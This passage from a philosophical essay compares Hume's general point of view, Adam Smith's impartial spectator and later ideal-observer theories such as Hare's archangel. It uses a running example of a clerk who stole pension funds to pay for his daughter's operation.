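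Approval begins with sympathy, which for Hume is a way of catching other people's feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* sets out the steps. Suppose a trustee visits a pensioner who is worried about money. The pensioner's face and voice give the trustee an idea of worry. Like everyone, the trustee also has a constant and very vivid awareness of self, and because the two people are alike and close together, some of this vividness passes to the idea. Hume thought that ideas and feelings differ only in how vivid they are, so an idea of worry that becomes vivid enough simply turns into worry. (Adam Smith gives a different account, on which we imagine ourselves in the other person's situation.)

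Sympathy can arise from the causes of a feeling as well as from its outward signs. Hume says that seeing the bandages laid out and the irons heated before a serious operation would fill him with pity and terror. Character traits are also causes of feeling. An honest bookkeeper tends to make pensioners secure, so when we think about the bookkeeper's honesty, we also think of that security and share some of the pensioners' pleasure in it. The pleasure we then take in the bookkeeper's character is approval. Dishonesty produces uneasiness, and so blame, in the same way. According to Hume, a trait can earn approval by being useful or immediately agreeable, either to the person who has it or to others.

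Hume argues by elimination that sympathy must be the source of moral approval. We approve of just people in distant countries and past ages who do nothing for us or our friends. Their justice pleases us because it tends to benefit society, and a means can please us only if its end does. But Hume thinks the good of strangers pleases us only through sympathy. This last step is doubtful, since someone might care about strangers on principle without sharing any of their feelings. In the Enquiry, Hume relies more on a general "humanity" or fellow-feeling, and says there is no need to ask why we have it, because explanations have to stop somewhere.

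People can feel this kind of sympathy without being willing to help. They can dislike a badly planned house on its owner's behalf and still refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. But Hume thought moral judgment was impossible without such sympathy. In the Enquiry, he argues that a person indifferent to human happiness and misery would be equally indifferent to virtue and vice. A wholly malicious creature would have the reverse of normal moral feelings and approve of whatever did harm. Firth could exclude such a creature only by requiring the observer to be otherwise normal. Hume likewise appeals to human nature, and doubts that anyone has ever been malicious without some motive such as revenge or envy.

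### The servant and Marcus Brutus

If approval comes from sympathy, it should vary with sympathy, and we sympathise more with friends than with strangers. Hume compares a hard-working, faithful servant with Marcus Brutus, the Roman senator who helped to kill Julius Caesar in the name of the republic. We may feel much more affection for the servant, whom we see every day, than for Brutus, whom we have only read about. Yet nobody concludes that the servant has the more admirable character. A critic might infer that our esteem for Brutus comes from something other than sympathy.

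Hume replies that we make similar corrections to what we see. A face gives less pleasure from twenty paces than from close up, but we don't say that it has become less beautiful, because we know how it would look if we went nearer. In the same way, we know that if we stood as close to Brutus as to the servant, we would admire Brutus more.

We have practical reasons to make the correction. Strangers become friends, so someone who judged people only by present feeling would keep changing their mind. Other people also see a person from different positions, and if everyone spoke only from their own, they could not talk about character together. In the *Conclusion* of the Enquiry, Hume connects this with the words we use. A trustee who calls the clerk "my enemy" is expressing a private feeling and doesn't need anyone to share it, but one who calls the clerk "vicious" expects the audience to agree,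 and so must speak from a position that they can take up too.

To reach the general point of view, spectators first set aside their own interest. They don't blame people merely for getting in their way, and they allow for some selfishness, since it is part of human nature.

Spectators then consider the people around the person they are judging, the "narrow circle" in which Hume says that person moves. One of his reasons is that human generosity seldom reaches far beyond friends and family, so it would be unreasonable to judge people by what they do for the whole world. The other is that the circle gives spectators with different interests the same thing to look at, since a clerk's colleagues are the same people whoever is judging. The size of the circle depends on the person's role. A statesman's circle is the whole country, and Hume accepts that we judge statesmen by what they do for their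 own citizens, regardless of the harm they do to rival countries.

Finally, spectators judge a trait by what it usually does, even when bad luck prevents it in a particular case. A generous person in a dungeon can't help anyone, but "virtue in rags is still virtue". Hume explains this by habit. When we think of generosity, we imagine the happiness it normally produces without checking whether anything is in the way. In the Enquiry he adds that a peach tree is no worse because snails have eaten its fruit.

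### When the heart does not follow

Sometimes the correction changes how we feel, but often it doesn't. Hume says experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, or at least our language "where the sentiments are more stubborn and inalterable". We may still love our servant more than Brutus while saying that Brutus was the better person. When we blame an ancient crime as severely as one committed nearby last week, he says, we mean that the ancient one would arouse the same disapproval if it were as close. The verdict depends on a feeling we know we would have, but we can reach it without having that feeling now. Hume thinks such verdicts are enough for conversation, sermons and the theatre, even though they often leave our loves and hatreds unchanged.

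When reason seems to tell us to be impartial and our passions refuse, Hume thinks that what we call reason is itself a *calm passion*, a settled preference that causes so little disturbance that we notice it mainly by its effects. Reason alone, in his view, cannot approve of anything. A calm passion can still be strong. Chamberlain's *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the “Common Point of View”* discusses Hume's example of a vote in ancient Athens, in which the citizens rejected a proposal knowing only that it would bring them some great advantage and that it was unjust. Hume thinks the advantage aroused only a calm desire because it was described so vaguely, and that a detailed picture of it would have tempted them violently. Similarly, trustees who heard only that the clerk had "a medical need in the family" would presumably feel a calm desire to help, and a more violent one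 if they then saw a photograph of the daughter.

Most scholars think that the general point of view corrects our moral feelings themselves. Chamberlain argues that, at least in the Enquiry, these feelings need no correction. Once we class a trait as benevolence, we habitually think of the happiness it usually causes, and we feel the same calm approval whether the benevolent person lives in England or China. Only other feelings, such as love, gratitude and anger, vary. On this reading, we take up the general point of view when we choose to express the calm feelings and keep quiet about the rest.

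This fits the example of the servant, where Hume writes of "love and kindness", and what he says in the Enquiry about moral words. It is harder to reconcile with his remark in the Treatise that our praise and blame grow fainter when their objects are remote. Chamberlain grants that some passages in the Treatise seem to support the usual reading. The two readings disagree about how much the spectator has to do, but on both, approval begins as a feeling that sympathy produces.

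### Should the standpoint be an ideal observer's?

*On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be* (Sayre-McCord, 1994) argues against reading Hume's spectator as an ideal observer, a reading it attributes to John Rawls, Jonathan Harrison and Firth, among others. The two are similar in that both ignore self-interest and look past accidents of distance. But an ideal observer knows the actual effects of someone's character on everybody and responds to all of them impartially, while Hume's spectator responds to the usual effects of a trait on the people around its owner and needs to know much less.

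Sayre-McCord thinks this is an advantage because the standard is meant to give people in conflict a shared way of judging. Two parents, for example, may come into conflict even though neither is selfish, because each sympathises with their own child. An ideal observer would not give them a shared way of judging. The trustees already disagree about what the theft will lead to over the years for everyone it affects, and their estimates of how an omniscient being would react to those effects would differ in the same way. Sayre-McCord concedes that everyone's best estimates might turn out close enough to end the dispute, but thinks it very unlikely.

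Judgments of colour are similar. Our standard is how things look to people with normal sight in daylight, and Sayre-McCord thinks we settled on those conditions for a reason. An observer who could see every wavelength would make finer distinctions than we do, but would be little help to two people choosing curtains.

Kawall answers in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* by comparing the observer to bats, whose reactions we can predict without occupying their standpoint. Kawall adds that most philosophers no longer think knowledge requires certainty, and suggests looking for evidence about the observer in people who were both well informed and good. Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for homeless people in New York in 1933, knew the city's poor intimately and took their suffering seriously. Kawall thinks that anyone who claims more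 knowledge or virtue would have changed her mind needs to explain why.

The comparison with bats is a little too favorable to the theory. We can predict what bats will do because people have watched many of them, but nobody has watched an ideal observer. Day's example helps if the observer has virtues like hers, as it does in one version that Kawall considers, but Firth left such virtues off the list. Examples like hers are also most useful where good people agree, and it is hard to know what Day would have said about the clerk.

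Kawall also argues that Hume's standpoint is no easier to reach. We often don't know people's real motives, how far their circle extends, or whether the people in it are jealous or vindictive. If spectators rely on what is generally known about the clerk, a good liar will fool them. If they must know the clerk's true character, they need more than ordinary human knowledge. Kawall compares the two standpoints to running at 100 and at 150 kilometres an hour, neither of which a person can do. Two people may also each believe they have taken up the general point of view, yet disagree about which of them has.

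The running comparison seems wrong. Nobody can run at 100 kilometres an hour, but colleagues often find out, after a few years, whether someone is honest with money. Trustees who disagree about how the clerk treats people can ask those people, but they have no similar way to learn how the theft will affect everyone it ever reaches. Still, Kawall is right that the general point of view won't end all disagreement, and that the difference in difficulty is a matter of degree.

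Kawall is right that an ideal observer's remoteness is no objection if the theory is meant only to set a standard of correctness. But if it is meant to explain how people with different loyalties can share a moral vocabulary, and to help them settle disputes, Sayre-McCord is right, because people can't coordinate by a standard they can't apply. Hume's arguments, which repeatedly refer to conversation and contradiction, mostly concern this second purpose.

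A standard that people can easily share may still leave out people who ought to count. Hume would have us judge a statesman by a circle of people that doesn't include the foreigners he ruins. Sayre-McCord replies on Hume's behalf that anyone who wants a wider standard must say why we should care about people for whom we have no sympathy or other feeling. That may explain why a wider standard wouldn't move us, but it doesn't show that the foreigners have no grounds for complaint.

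### Ben-Moshe's two stages

In *Hume's General Point of View*, Ben-Moshe sets out further difficulties with the Treatise account and tries to repair them. The clerk may be kind at home and careless at work, so no single circle sees the clerk's whole character. The people in a circle may be biased. A trustee who lives among the pensioners will sympathise with them more than a trustee who lives abroad will, so the problem of distance returns.

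Ben-Moshe's solution has two stages. First, each spectator sympathises with at least some of the people in at least some of the clerk's circles. By doing so, they learn how the clerk affects those people and gain some control over their own partiality, though nobody does either completely. Then the spectators talk to each other. A trustee who has met the pensioners and a nurse who knows only the family can correct each other. The spectators aim for unbiased sympathy and full, unbiased knowledge of how the clerk's traits affect everyone in all the circles. The standard of virtue is the verdict they would reach if they achieved this, even if they never quite do.

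The model for this is Hume's 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", in which the joint verdict of good critics settles what is beautiful. Ben-Moshe admits that Hume never applied the two stages to the general point of view, and offers them as a reconstruction. The reconstruction is attractive because the idealisation extends only as far as the clerk's circles, so people can get fairly close to it by ordinary means, and because it explains what they are trying to find out when they compare impressions.

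Ben-Moshe also expects spectators who reached this condition to agree, but this prediction is open to the same doubt as Firth's similar one. People who knew exactly what the clerk was like as a parent and as an employee would still have to weigh one against the other. Hume says the ultimate test of merit is whether there is any relationship we would not want to have with the person. Most of us would be glad to have had the clerk as a parent, but would not want the clerk looking after our savings. By this test the clerk's character isn't perfect, but the test doesn't measure how bad it is.

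### The clerk from the general point of view

A trustee who follows Hume's method sets aside any special concern for a relative among the 300 pensioners and any worry about the fund's reputation. The relevant people are the daughter, the clerk's colleagues, and the pensioners, who count even if they have never met the clerk, because the clerk looks after their money. The trustee then asks what usually follows when someone with the clerk's traits has charge of other people's money. Whether the operation succeeded doesn't affect the answer, since that depended on luck.

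One trait is devotion to a child, which Hume would count as a virtue. Another is a readiness to take money held in trust when the family needs it. The theft may have done more good than harm, if a child's life was at stake and each pensioner lost only £40. But Hume does not expect every just act to do good. He says that judges sometimes take from a poor man to give to a rich one, and that if we looked at each case alone, deciding against the law would be humane as often as following it. We approve of justice because the whole system of rules benefits everyone. A readiness to break those rules is therefore a vice in someone who looks after a pension fund, even if breaking them did some good this time.

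How much the trustees should blame the clerk depends on how settled this readiness is. If the clerk had been honest for thirty years and took the money in a single week of panic, the theft is poor evidence of dishonesty, and on Hume's theory the trustees have little else to blame. They could not condemn the act apart from what it showed about the clerk. Firth's observer, by contrast, could disapprove of the act itself.

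A trustee who has met the daughter but knows the pensioners only as a list of names will mostly pity the family, and reflection may not change that. The trustee can still sincerely call the clerk dishonest, knowing that an afternoon with the pensioners would arouse the missing disapproval.

### What Hume's judge has to feel

Hume's judge must be capable of sympathy and may have almost any other feeling. Unlike Firth's observer, Hume's judge can be fond of this particular clerk or hold a grudge, but must leave such feelings out of the verdict. Hume's judge is therefore not dispassionate in either sense of the word.

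Scholars disagree about what Hume took a moral judgment to be, so it is less clear how much the judge must feel at the time. On one reading described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a moral judgment is a feeling or expresses one, so a trustee who felt nothing about the clerk could not make a moral judgment. On another reading, it is a belief that a trait would cause approval or disapproval in a suitable spectator. This second reading fits the comparison with Brutus better, since we praise him based on what we know we would feel.

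The encyclopedia also reports a view on which people who have acquired moral concepts through their feelings can then infer some verdicts from the facts. A trustee too tired to feel anything by the end of a long hearing could still judge the clerk this way. Someone who had never felt anything for anybody could learn which traits other people call vices, much as a person blind from birth learns that blood is red, and might come to use the word very accurately. But on Hume's account, they would be relying on other people's feelings.

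## Adam Smith's impartial spectator

Hume thought that spectators catch other people's feelings, but his friend Adam Smith thought that sympathy takes an effort of imagination. He argues in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that we can't perceive what another person feels through our senses, even if it is our own brother on the rack. We can only imagine being on the rack ourselves, which makes us feel something similar but weaker. A crowd watching a tightrope walker twists and sways because everyone imagines being on the rope.

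Smith used this idea to explain approval and then to describe a judge whose approval sets the moral standard. This judge, the impartial spectator, is a well-informed person with no stake in the matter who imagines the feelings of those involved.

### Feeling what the other person does not

For Smith, sympathy responds to someone's situation more than to their visible emotion, so we can feel things on people's behalf that they don't feel themselves. We blush for someone too brazen to be embarrassed. We pity a man who has lost his reason, though he may be laughing and singing. A mother listening to her sick baby shares its pain and also fears for its future, while the baby feels only its present discomfort.

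The rest of the theory depends on this gap, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains. If what I feel for you can differ from what you feel, I can ask whether your feeling suits your situation. A pensioner who never noticed the missing £40 doesn't resent the theft, but a trustee who imagines having relied on the clerk may resent it on the pensioner's behalf. We are also slow to share anger when we don't know its cause. A trustee who walks in on a pensioner shouting at the clerk tends to side with the clerk until someone explains that the clerk stole from the fund.

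Near the end of the book, Smith asks for a more ambitious kind of imagining. If your only son has died, I should imagine being you, rather than ask how I would feel if I had a son and lost him but kept my own character and profession. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity*, calls this other-oriented sympathy and considers it the proper form because it is not rooted in self-love. The difference matters to the pensioners because a trustee on a large salary who imagines losing £40 will feel almost nothing. The trustee needs to imagine losing it as someone who has to budget for heating every week.

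The risk with this kind of sympathy is that if I imagined being the clerk in every respect, I would presumably feel as the clerk did and find nothing to criticise. Ben-Moshe holds that we become fully capable of other-oriented sympathy only from the impartial standpoint, which keeps our self-love from interfering. This suggests that the trustee can avoid the problem by imagining being the clerk, and being a pensioner, to learn what the theft meant to each, and then judging from a position that belongs to neither.

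### Approval as shared feeling

According to Smith, to approve of someone's feeling is to find that we share it when we imagine being in their place. He compares this to approving of an opinion. If the argument that convinced you also convinces me, I can't help approving of your conviction. The strength of a feeling counts as well as its kind, so if your grief is stronger than my compassion can match, I disapprove of it to that extent.

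Smith considers an apparent counterexample. A stranger passes us in great distress, someone tells us that the stranger's father has just died, and we approve of his grief while thinking about something else. Smith answers that we know from experience that we would share the grief if we took the time to picture his situation. Hume takes a similar view of our praise for Marcus Brutus.

So far, approval is only agreement between two people, and both may be wrong. Two trustees who despise clerks will approve of each other's contempt. Smith therefore measures moral approval by the sympathy of an impartial and well-informed spectator.

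### Two judgments of the clerk

Smith distinguishes the propriety of an act from its merit. Propriety depends on whether the motive suits the situation that prompted it, and we judge it by trying to share the motive. Merit, which makes an act deserve reward or punishment, depends on the good or harm that the motive aims at or tends to produce. We judge it by trying to share the gratitude or resentment of the people affected. In *The Analysis of the Sense of Merit and Demerit*, a chapter of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith calls the first direct sympathy and the second indirect sympathy. He thinks we can't fully share someone's gratitude unless we approve of the benefactor's motives, and can't fully share resentment against someone whose motives we approve of.

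The spectator can easily share a parent's fear for a sick daughter, but not the decision to steal. In a very similar case, Smith says that a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if the money would help the thief far more than its loss would harm the owner. The thief treats himself as better than his neighbour and breaks a rule that everyone's security depends on. By this standard the clerk's act was improper, no matter how much the operation mattered or how little each pensioner lost.

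It is less obvious that this verdict comes from sympathy. A trustee who imagined the daughter's fear of dying, and then 300 people's annoyance at being £40 short, might well take the clerk's side. Smith needs the pensioners to resent something besides the financial loss, and presumably they do. Someone who would gladly have given £40 to a collection for the operation may still be furious that the clerk took it without asking. Smith also thinks we form moral rules by generalising from what we have approved and disapproved of in particular cases. A trustee who applies the rule against theft is therefore relying on many earlier reactions as well as today's.

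The clerk's motive affects how much blame is due. Smith calls the preference that parents give their own children "unjust", but adds that we easily pardon too much parental love and never hate it. A spectator who partly shares the clerk's motive can only partly share the pensioners' resentment. For Smith, resentment is proper only to the degree that the spectator can go along with it, and the proper punishment is no harsher than an uninvolved person would be glad to see. The spectator might agree with a pensioner who wants the clerk dismissed, but not with one who wants the whole family ruined.

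Smith adds that in very hard situations we judge people by two standards, perfection and how close most people come to it. The clerk plainly falls short of perfection. To apply the second standard, the trustees would need to know what most parents do when they are frightened and have access to £12,000.

Smith's spectator, unlike Hume's, also responds to luck. Ben-Moshe notes that Smith thought outcomes influence even the impartial spectator "in some measure". The spectator will probably judge the clerk less harshly if the daughter recovers than if she dies during the operation, although the clerk did the same thing either way. Smith considered this an irregularity in our feelings, but he still attributed it to the spectator.

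### How people come to have a spectator

Unlike Firth, who composed his observer from a list of traits, Smith describes how people come to imagine a spectator as they grow up. Other people's judgments show us our conduct from outside, like a mirror. We learn to anticipate these judgments, and so to divide ourselves into a person who acts and a person who judges. Then we discover that some of our critics and admirers are misinformed or have something to gain. Because we want to deserve praise as well as receive it, their approval no longer satisfies us. We imagine instead how someone who knew the facts and had no stake would see us. Smith calls this imagined judge our conscience.

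The spectator feels less than the people it judges. Smith explains that when we imagine another person's suffering, we keep remembering that we are safe. The sufferer longs for others to share the feeling, realises that they can't feel it as strongly, and tones it down to a level they can follow. Meanwhile, the others try harder to imagine every detail. Their feelings never become identical, but they can harmonise. Company can calm us without anyone intending it. An acquaintance calms us more than a friend does, and a group of strangers more still, because we expect less sympathy from them and start to see our troubles as they do.

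But the lower pitch may not be the correct one. If the spectator feels less only because imagination is weak, a better spectator would feel more, and a perfect one might be as frightened as the clerk was. Smith answers that people who can't share one another's feelings become intolerable to each other, and that they can share them only at a level both can reach. This explains why we need a common level, but it doesn't show that a mourner who stays above it has made a mistake. Smith softens the demand for misfortunes so heavy that nobody could reduce their grief to the spectator's level. He thinks people who get partway there still deserve praise.

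Smith's spectator has ordinary human emotions in a moderate form, including grief, gratitude and resentment. It has no special connection with anyone, so it is dispassionate, but only in Firth's narrow sense. Firth's observer may have such emotions, but Smith's spectator needs them because it approves of people by sharing what they feel.

### The earthquake and the little finger

Smith's best-known example concerns how little we naturally feel for people far away. He supposes that an earthquake has swallowed up China, and asks how a humane man in Europe would take the news. The man would express his sorrow, reflect on life's uncertainty, perhaps speculate about the effect on trade, and then carry on as before. If he expected to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight, but he would sleep soundly after the deaths of a hundred million people he had never seen.

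Smith then asks whether this man would sacrifice the hundred million to save his finger. He thinks that nobody would, even though the man is more upset about losing his finger than about their deaths. Smith argues that benevolence can't explain this, because it is only a "feeble spark" compared with self-love. Instead, he thinks the man consults the impartial spectator, who reminds him that he is one person among many and that others would rightly detest him for preferring himself so shamefully. The man refuses the sacrifice out of love for what is honourable and for the dignity of his own character.

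Smith seems too confident that nobody would sacrifice strangers to save a finger. The slave trade was flourishing when he wrote, and many of the people who invested in it were ruining strangers for gains worth much less to them than a finger. Perhaps they found it easier because they never saw the harm and their neighbours were doing the same.

Smith doesn't conclude that the man should grieve more for China. He mocks the "whining and melancholy moralists" who think we should be unhappy as long as anyone else is. He estimates that twenty people are doing at least tolerably well for every one in pain or misery, and he argues that our distress is no use to people we can neither help nor harm. That last point was more plausible in 1759, before people could send money to earthquake survivors within a minute. Smith himself holds that when other people's happiness depends on what we do, we may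 not simply put our own interests first.

### Too little feeling

According to Smith, the pitch of emotion that a spectator can share lies somewhere in the middle, so the spectator does not always recommend restraint. Smith calls an excess of grief or resentment "weakness" or "fury", and a lack of it "insensibility" or "want of spirit".

Smith partly rejects the ancient Stoics' teaching that people should regard their own misfortunes as they would a neighbour's. Epictetus observed that when a neighbour's son dies, we accept it as part of the ordinary course of things, and he said we should do the same when our own son dies. Smith largely agrees about misfortunes that strike us directly, such as pain or poverty, where we admire people who come close to Stoic indifference. But he thinks a man who minded his own son's death no more than the death of anyone else's son would earn our strongest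 disapproval, whereas we forgive parents who feel too much. Smith says novelists and playwrights like Richardson and Racine are better teachers on such subjects than the Stoics.

Firth's observer could approve of parents who put their own children first, but Smith's spectator expects it of them, because it shares a parent's love when it imagines being a parent. If the clerk had taken the news of the daughter's illness calmly, reflected that many children fall ill, and gone back to the accounts, the spectator would have been appalled, even though the pensioners would have kept their money.

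Smith wants virtuous people to identify with the spectator, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This means having the feelings the spectator would approve of in their situation, which for parents include a special love for their own children. A good parent therefore needs different feelings from a good judge of parents.

### What uncorrected empathy does

Experiments support Smith's view that natural sympathy is partial. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), the American psychologist C. Daniel Batson and colleagues had students listen to an interview with a seriously ill child called Sheri Summers, who was on a charity's waiting list for help. They asked some students to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. Both groups could then move her up the list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Of the students who listened objectively, 33%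 moved her up, compared with 73% of those who imagined her feelings.

The experiment shows that sympathy needs correction, but it doesn't test whether correction works. Imagining the child's feelings is close to what Smith meant by sympathy, which is why the result seems to favour a judge who has none. Smith's spectator, though, would also have imagined being the children who lost their places. The students heard from only one child, and nobody asked them to imagine being the others.

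The students who favoured Sheri agreed with the others that doing so was less fair and less moral than leaving the list alone. Empathy seems to have changed what they did more than what they thought was right. By contrast, Smith's European would still act well despite his partial feelings.

The American philosopher Jesse Prinz, who wrote *Against Empathy* (2011), objects that correction by an impartial spectator asks too much of ordinary people. The trustees can hardly enter into 300 people's lives during a meeting, and most moral judgments allow much less time. Prinz thinks moral judgments rest on emotions such as anger, guilt and admiration, which we can have without first sharing anybody else's feelings, so he isn't asking for a judge without emotions. But anger and admiration are also biased in favour of our friends, so they would need correcting too.

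Defenders of what some philosophers call reflective empathy reply that we can examine an empathetic response afterward, asking whom it leaves out and whether we would feel the same for someone else in that position. This is much easier than imagining everyone's feelings at once. For example, a trustee moved by a photograph of the daughter may only need to notice that there were no photographs of the pensioners.

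Smith suggests that correcting our feelings becomes easier with practice. From his desk, the distant mountains looked smaller than the little window he saw them through, but he could easily tell they were bigger. He says we learn to correct our feelings in the same way, until we barely notice we are doing it. General rules also help, because a trustee who knows that theft is wrong doesn't have to work it out again from 300 people's feelings.

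These replies seem right about familiar cases. Many of Batson's students apparently knew that favouring Sheri was unfair and favoured her anyway, so their difficulty was in acting on the correction.

### Wanting to deserve approval

If rightness consists in a spectator's approval, someone who wants to do right seems to want approval. The philosopher Nick Zangwill objects that this is the wrong motive, since people sometimes do things simply because they are right. Ben-Moshe replies with Smith's distinction between wanting praise and wanting to be worthy of it, and gives an example of how the second desire might develop. A mother praises her son for a drawing that his brother made. He enjoys the praise at first, but later it bothers him because she has her facts wrong. When she praises his own drawings, he may begin to suspect that she would praise anything he did, and want the opinion of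 someone who isn't his mother. By then he wants the approval of an informed and disinterested judge, and knowing that such a judge would approve can satisfy him even if nobody around him does.

This answer risks circularity if "worthy of approval" just means what the impartial spectator would approve of. Ben-Moshe replies that the child wants to deserve praise before he has any clear idea of who could judge whether he does, so the spectator isn't the original object of the desire. The desire and the standard develop together.

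The account gives a believable picture of how people come to care about an imaginary judge. But the desire to be worthy of approval is still partly about oneself. Smith says that love of our own dignity is what stops us from sacrificing strangers, whereas the pensioners might prefer a clerk who left their money alone for their sake. Ben-Moshe also has to address people who don't want to be worthy of approval at all, but doubts that there are many and thinks we might not be able to make sense of applying moral standards to them. The second claim seems wrong about the clerk, because the pensioners would not withdraw their complaint if it turned out that the clerk had never cared about deserving anyone's approval.

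### Why this judge and not another

David Enoch asks why a theory should use an idealised judge if there is no independent moral truth for the judge to detect. Ben-Moshe's answer starts from how people already judge conduct, which is at first by approving or disapproving of it. We learn that ignorance and self-interest distort these reactions, so we look for better judges and eventually imagine one. Ben-Moshe argues that because approval was our measure of conduct from the beginning, it is reasonable to think that the imagined judge's approval determines what is right and isn't merely evidence of it.

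The last step is the weakest. Someone can accept that we begin with our reactions and still agree with Enoch that we discard the biased ones because they mislead us about the facts. Ben-Moshe leaves that possibility open and claims only that Smith's spectator provides what our practice most needs, a standard that doesn't depend on any actual group's approval and by which everyone could be mistaken.

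Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, gives a more practical reason: acting on our immediate reactions gets us into trouble we want to avoid. We idealise in whatever way best avoids that trouble, so different kinds of trouble require different judges. Kauppinen imagines a pop star, Lady Giga, who dresses brilliantly and is mean to her assistants. A good critic would endorse admiring her but an impartial spectator would not, so she is admirable aesthetically but not morally.

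On Kauppinen's account, moral evaluation exists to prevent conflict between people with competing goals, so that more of them get what they want. If each trustee sides with their own relatives, they will never agree, but an impartial standpoint gives them a way to reach a decision. This justifies making the judge impartial, whereas Sobel's example of ice-cream tasting justified only giving the judge information.

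However, there are other ways to prevent conflict. The trustees could always defer to the oldest of them, or the pensioners could be too frightened to complain. Kauppinen can object that these arrangements leave many people's desires unsatisfied. But he would then be assuming that the purpose of moral evaluation includes satisfying everyone's desires, not only those of the powerful, and Enoch could ask why it should.

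Even if we have a reason to idealise, Smith's spectator, with its human weaknesses, may not be a good enough ideal. Sayre-McCord proposed testing a moral standard by asking whether it survives our own scrutiny, but it is hard to say which standard that scrutiny should use. If the spectator judged itself, it would automatically approve of its own reactions, since to approve of a feeling is to find that it matches one's own. If we asked a different judge, we would have to explain why that judge wasn't setting the moral standard in the first place.

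Sayre-McCord later suggested asking whether the spectator would approve of our relying on it. Ben-Moshe says that the spectator could have no conceivable reason not to approve, so this test is trivial too. That conclusion seems hasty, because if people who tried to consult the spectator usually mistook their own prejudices for its verdicts, an informed spectator might well prefer that they follow simple rules.

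Ben-Moshe's own test is whether we can recognise the spectator as the best version of ourselves. Most people could come close to the standpoint of Smith's spectator by learning the facts, using their imagination and sympathising with others, but nobody could see themselves in Firth's omniscient observer. Ben-Moshe justifies the test by arguing that any higher standard would be unintelligible to us or fail to move us. The test gives us a reason to prefer Smith's spectator to Firth's observer. It is less useful for choosing between human spectators, because a slaveholder could easily recognise himself in one who thought that slaves didn't count.

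### Judging one's own society

If people build the spectator from their neighbours' reactions, a spectator built among slaveholders may approve of slavery. Some scholars think Smith's spectator expresses only the normal reactions of a particular group, and parts of the book support them. Ben-Moshe reports that Smith observed that manners thought very polite in Russia would seem barbarous at the French court, and that he believed each nation's manners usually suited its circumstances. But Smith also condemned the ancient Greek practice of killing unwanted infants, even though long custom had made it respectable, and in an early edition he described the spectator as "merely a man in general".

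Ben-Moshe reconciles these passages by distinguishing a *societal* spectator from a *universal* one. The societal spectator is informed and impartial but applies its own society's standards, including its views about who matters. The universal spectator considers the interests and perspectives of everyone affected. It limits local customs without replacing them. For example, it can allow the Russians and the French to have different manners but forbid slavery in both societies. John Rawls objected that a sympathetic spectator merges separate people into one, but Ben-Moshe denies that Smith's does.

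Ben-Moshe also describes how someone might get from one to the other. Slaveholders already agree that a judge should be impartial when two slaveholders quarrel. If a slaveholder learns more about the slaves and imagines being in their situation, the slaves' interests begin to count. That makes it easier for him to imagine being one of the slaves, and eventually to see them as equals.

Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist and published an essay against the slave trade in 1788. Newton corrected his readers' false beliefs about Africans. To those who called them savages, he replied that he had often slept safely in their towns, in a house full of trade goods with only a mat for a door, which no sensible person would try in London. He also imagined the captives' point of view. Many had never seen the sea before and thought that the crew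 had bought them to eat, so their resistance did not surprise him. Newton wrote that his conscience obliged him to accept shame for his part in a trade that "contradicts the feelings of humanity".

Newton's case shows that someone formed by a slave-trading society can come to condemn slavery by the means Smith describes, and how slowly this can happen. Newton knew the trade at first hand, but he first took command of a slave ship after his religious conversion in 1748, and he published his essay forty years after converting. Knowledge and contact were evidently not enough while his living depended on the trade. His appeals to the reader also rely heavily on resemblance. He compares African women's modesty with that of English women and asks mothers to think of their own babies, so readers who saw less resemblance would presumably have felt less.

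Ben-Moshe could reply that the universal spectator's verdict on slavery is correct however few people reach it. But that is true only if leaving the slaves out is arbitrary, which the slaveholders denied. Much of their case rested on false beliefs about Africans, which better information would have corrected, but information alone would not have made them care about the slaves. Ben-Moshe considers whether the spectator also needs benevolence, and decides that knowledge, impartiality and sympathy are enough. Slaveholders who shared the slaves' feelings would have had to care what happened to them, although they might still have cared more about losing money.

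## Observers defined by benevolence

Ben-Moshe does not list benevolence among the judge's traits, but other philosophers make it the judge's only motive, understood as equal care for everyone. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that people weighing their own happiness against that of others should be as impartial as "a disinterested and benevolent spectator". Utilitarians like Mill hold that the best act is the one that produces the most total happiness or welfare, and several later writers have linked that view to a spectator of this kind. Campbell traced these references and found that hardly anyone had argued for such a spectator.

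### Hare's archangel

The British philosopher R. M. Hare tried to show that logic and knowledge alone would lead a judge to equal concern for everyone. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he imagines an archangel with superhuman knowledge, superhuman powers of thought and no moral weakness. Suppose that the archangel is considering whether the clerk ought to take the £12,000. Hare's argument runs roughly as follows:

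1. To say that the clerk ought to take the money is to prescribe taking it, both here and in every case exactly like this one.
2. Those cases include imaginary ones in which the archangel is the daughter or one of the pensioners.
3. The archangel can't fully know what a pensioner wants, and how badly, without coming to want the same thing just as strongly for the case in which it is that pensioner.
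4. The archangel therefore has a preference of its own on behalf of each person involved. It settles the conflicts among them as anyone settles a conflict between two desires, by giving more weight to the stronger.

The first step relies on what Hare took to be the logic of moral words. *Richard Hare*, an online profile of the philosopher, illustrates it with a promise. If I say it is wrong for me to break a promise to you, but not for you to break the same promise to me when only our roles differ, my reasoning has gone wrong. By the fourth step, the archangel favours whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together, so Hare's logic has led to a form of utilitarianism.

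The third step is the most doubtful. Someone who has just given up smoking may know exactly how badly they will want a cigarette next week, and still not want anyone to give them one. If people can fully understand their own future preferences without wanting them satisfied, the archangel could presumably do the same with a pensioner's.

Hare did not expect people to reason like archangels, because we seldom have the knowledge, the time or the impartiality. He thought we should normally follow firm, simple rules, so a clerk brought up on good ones would never have started adding up preferences. He reserved the archangel's method for choosing the rules and settling conflicts between them.

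The argument requires the archangel to have preferences and to understand what other people's experiences are like, but not to be fond of anyone. Its impartiality comes from the meaning of "ought".

### Campbell's observer

Campbell doesn't try to derive concern for others from anything else. The observer in this theory simply has it, and has as little else as possible. Campbell defines it by four traits:

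- It is *properly informed*, meaning that it knows all the relevant non-moral facts.
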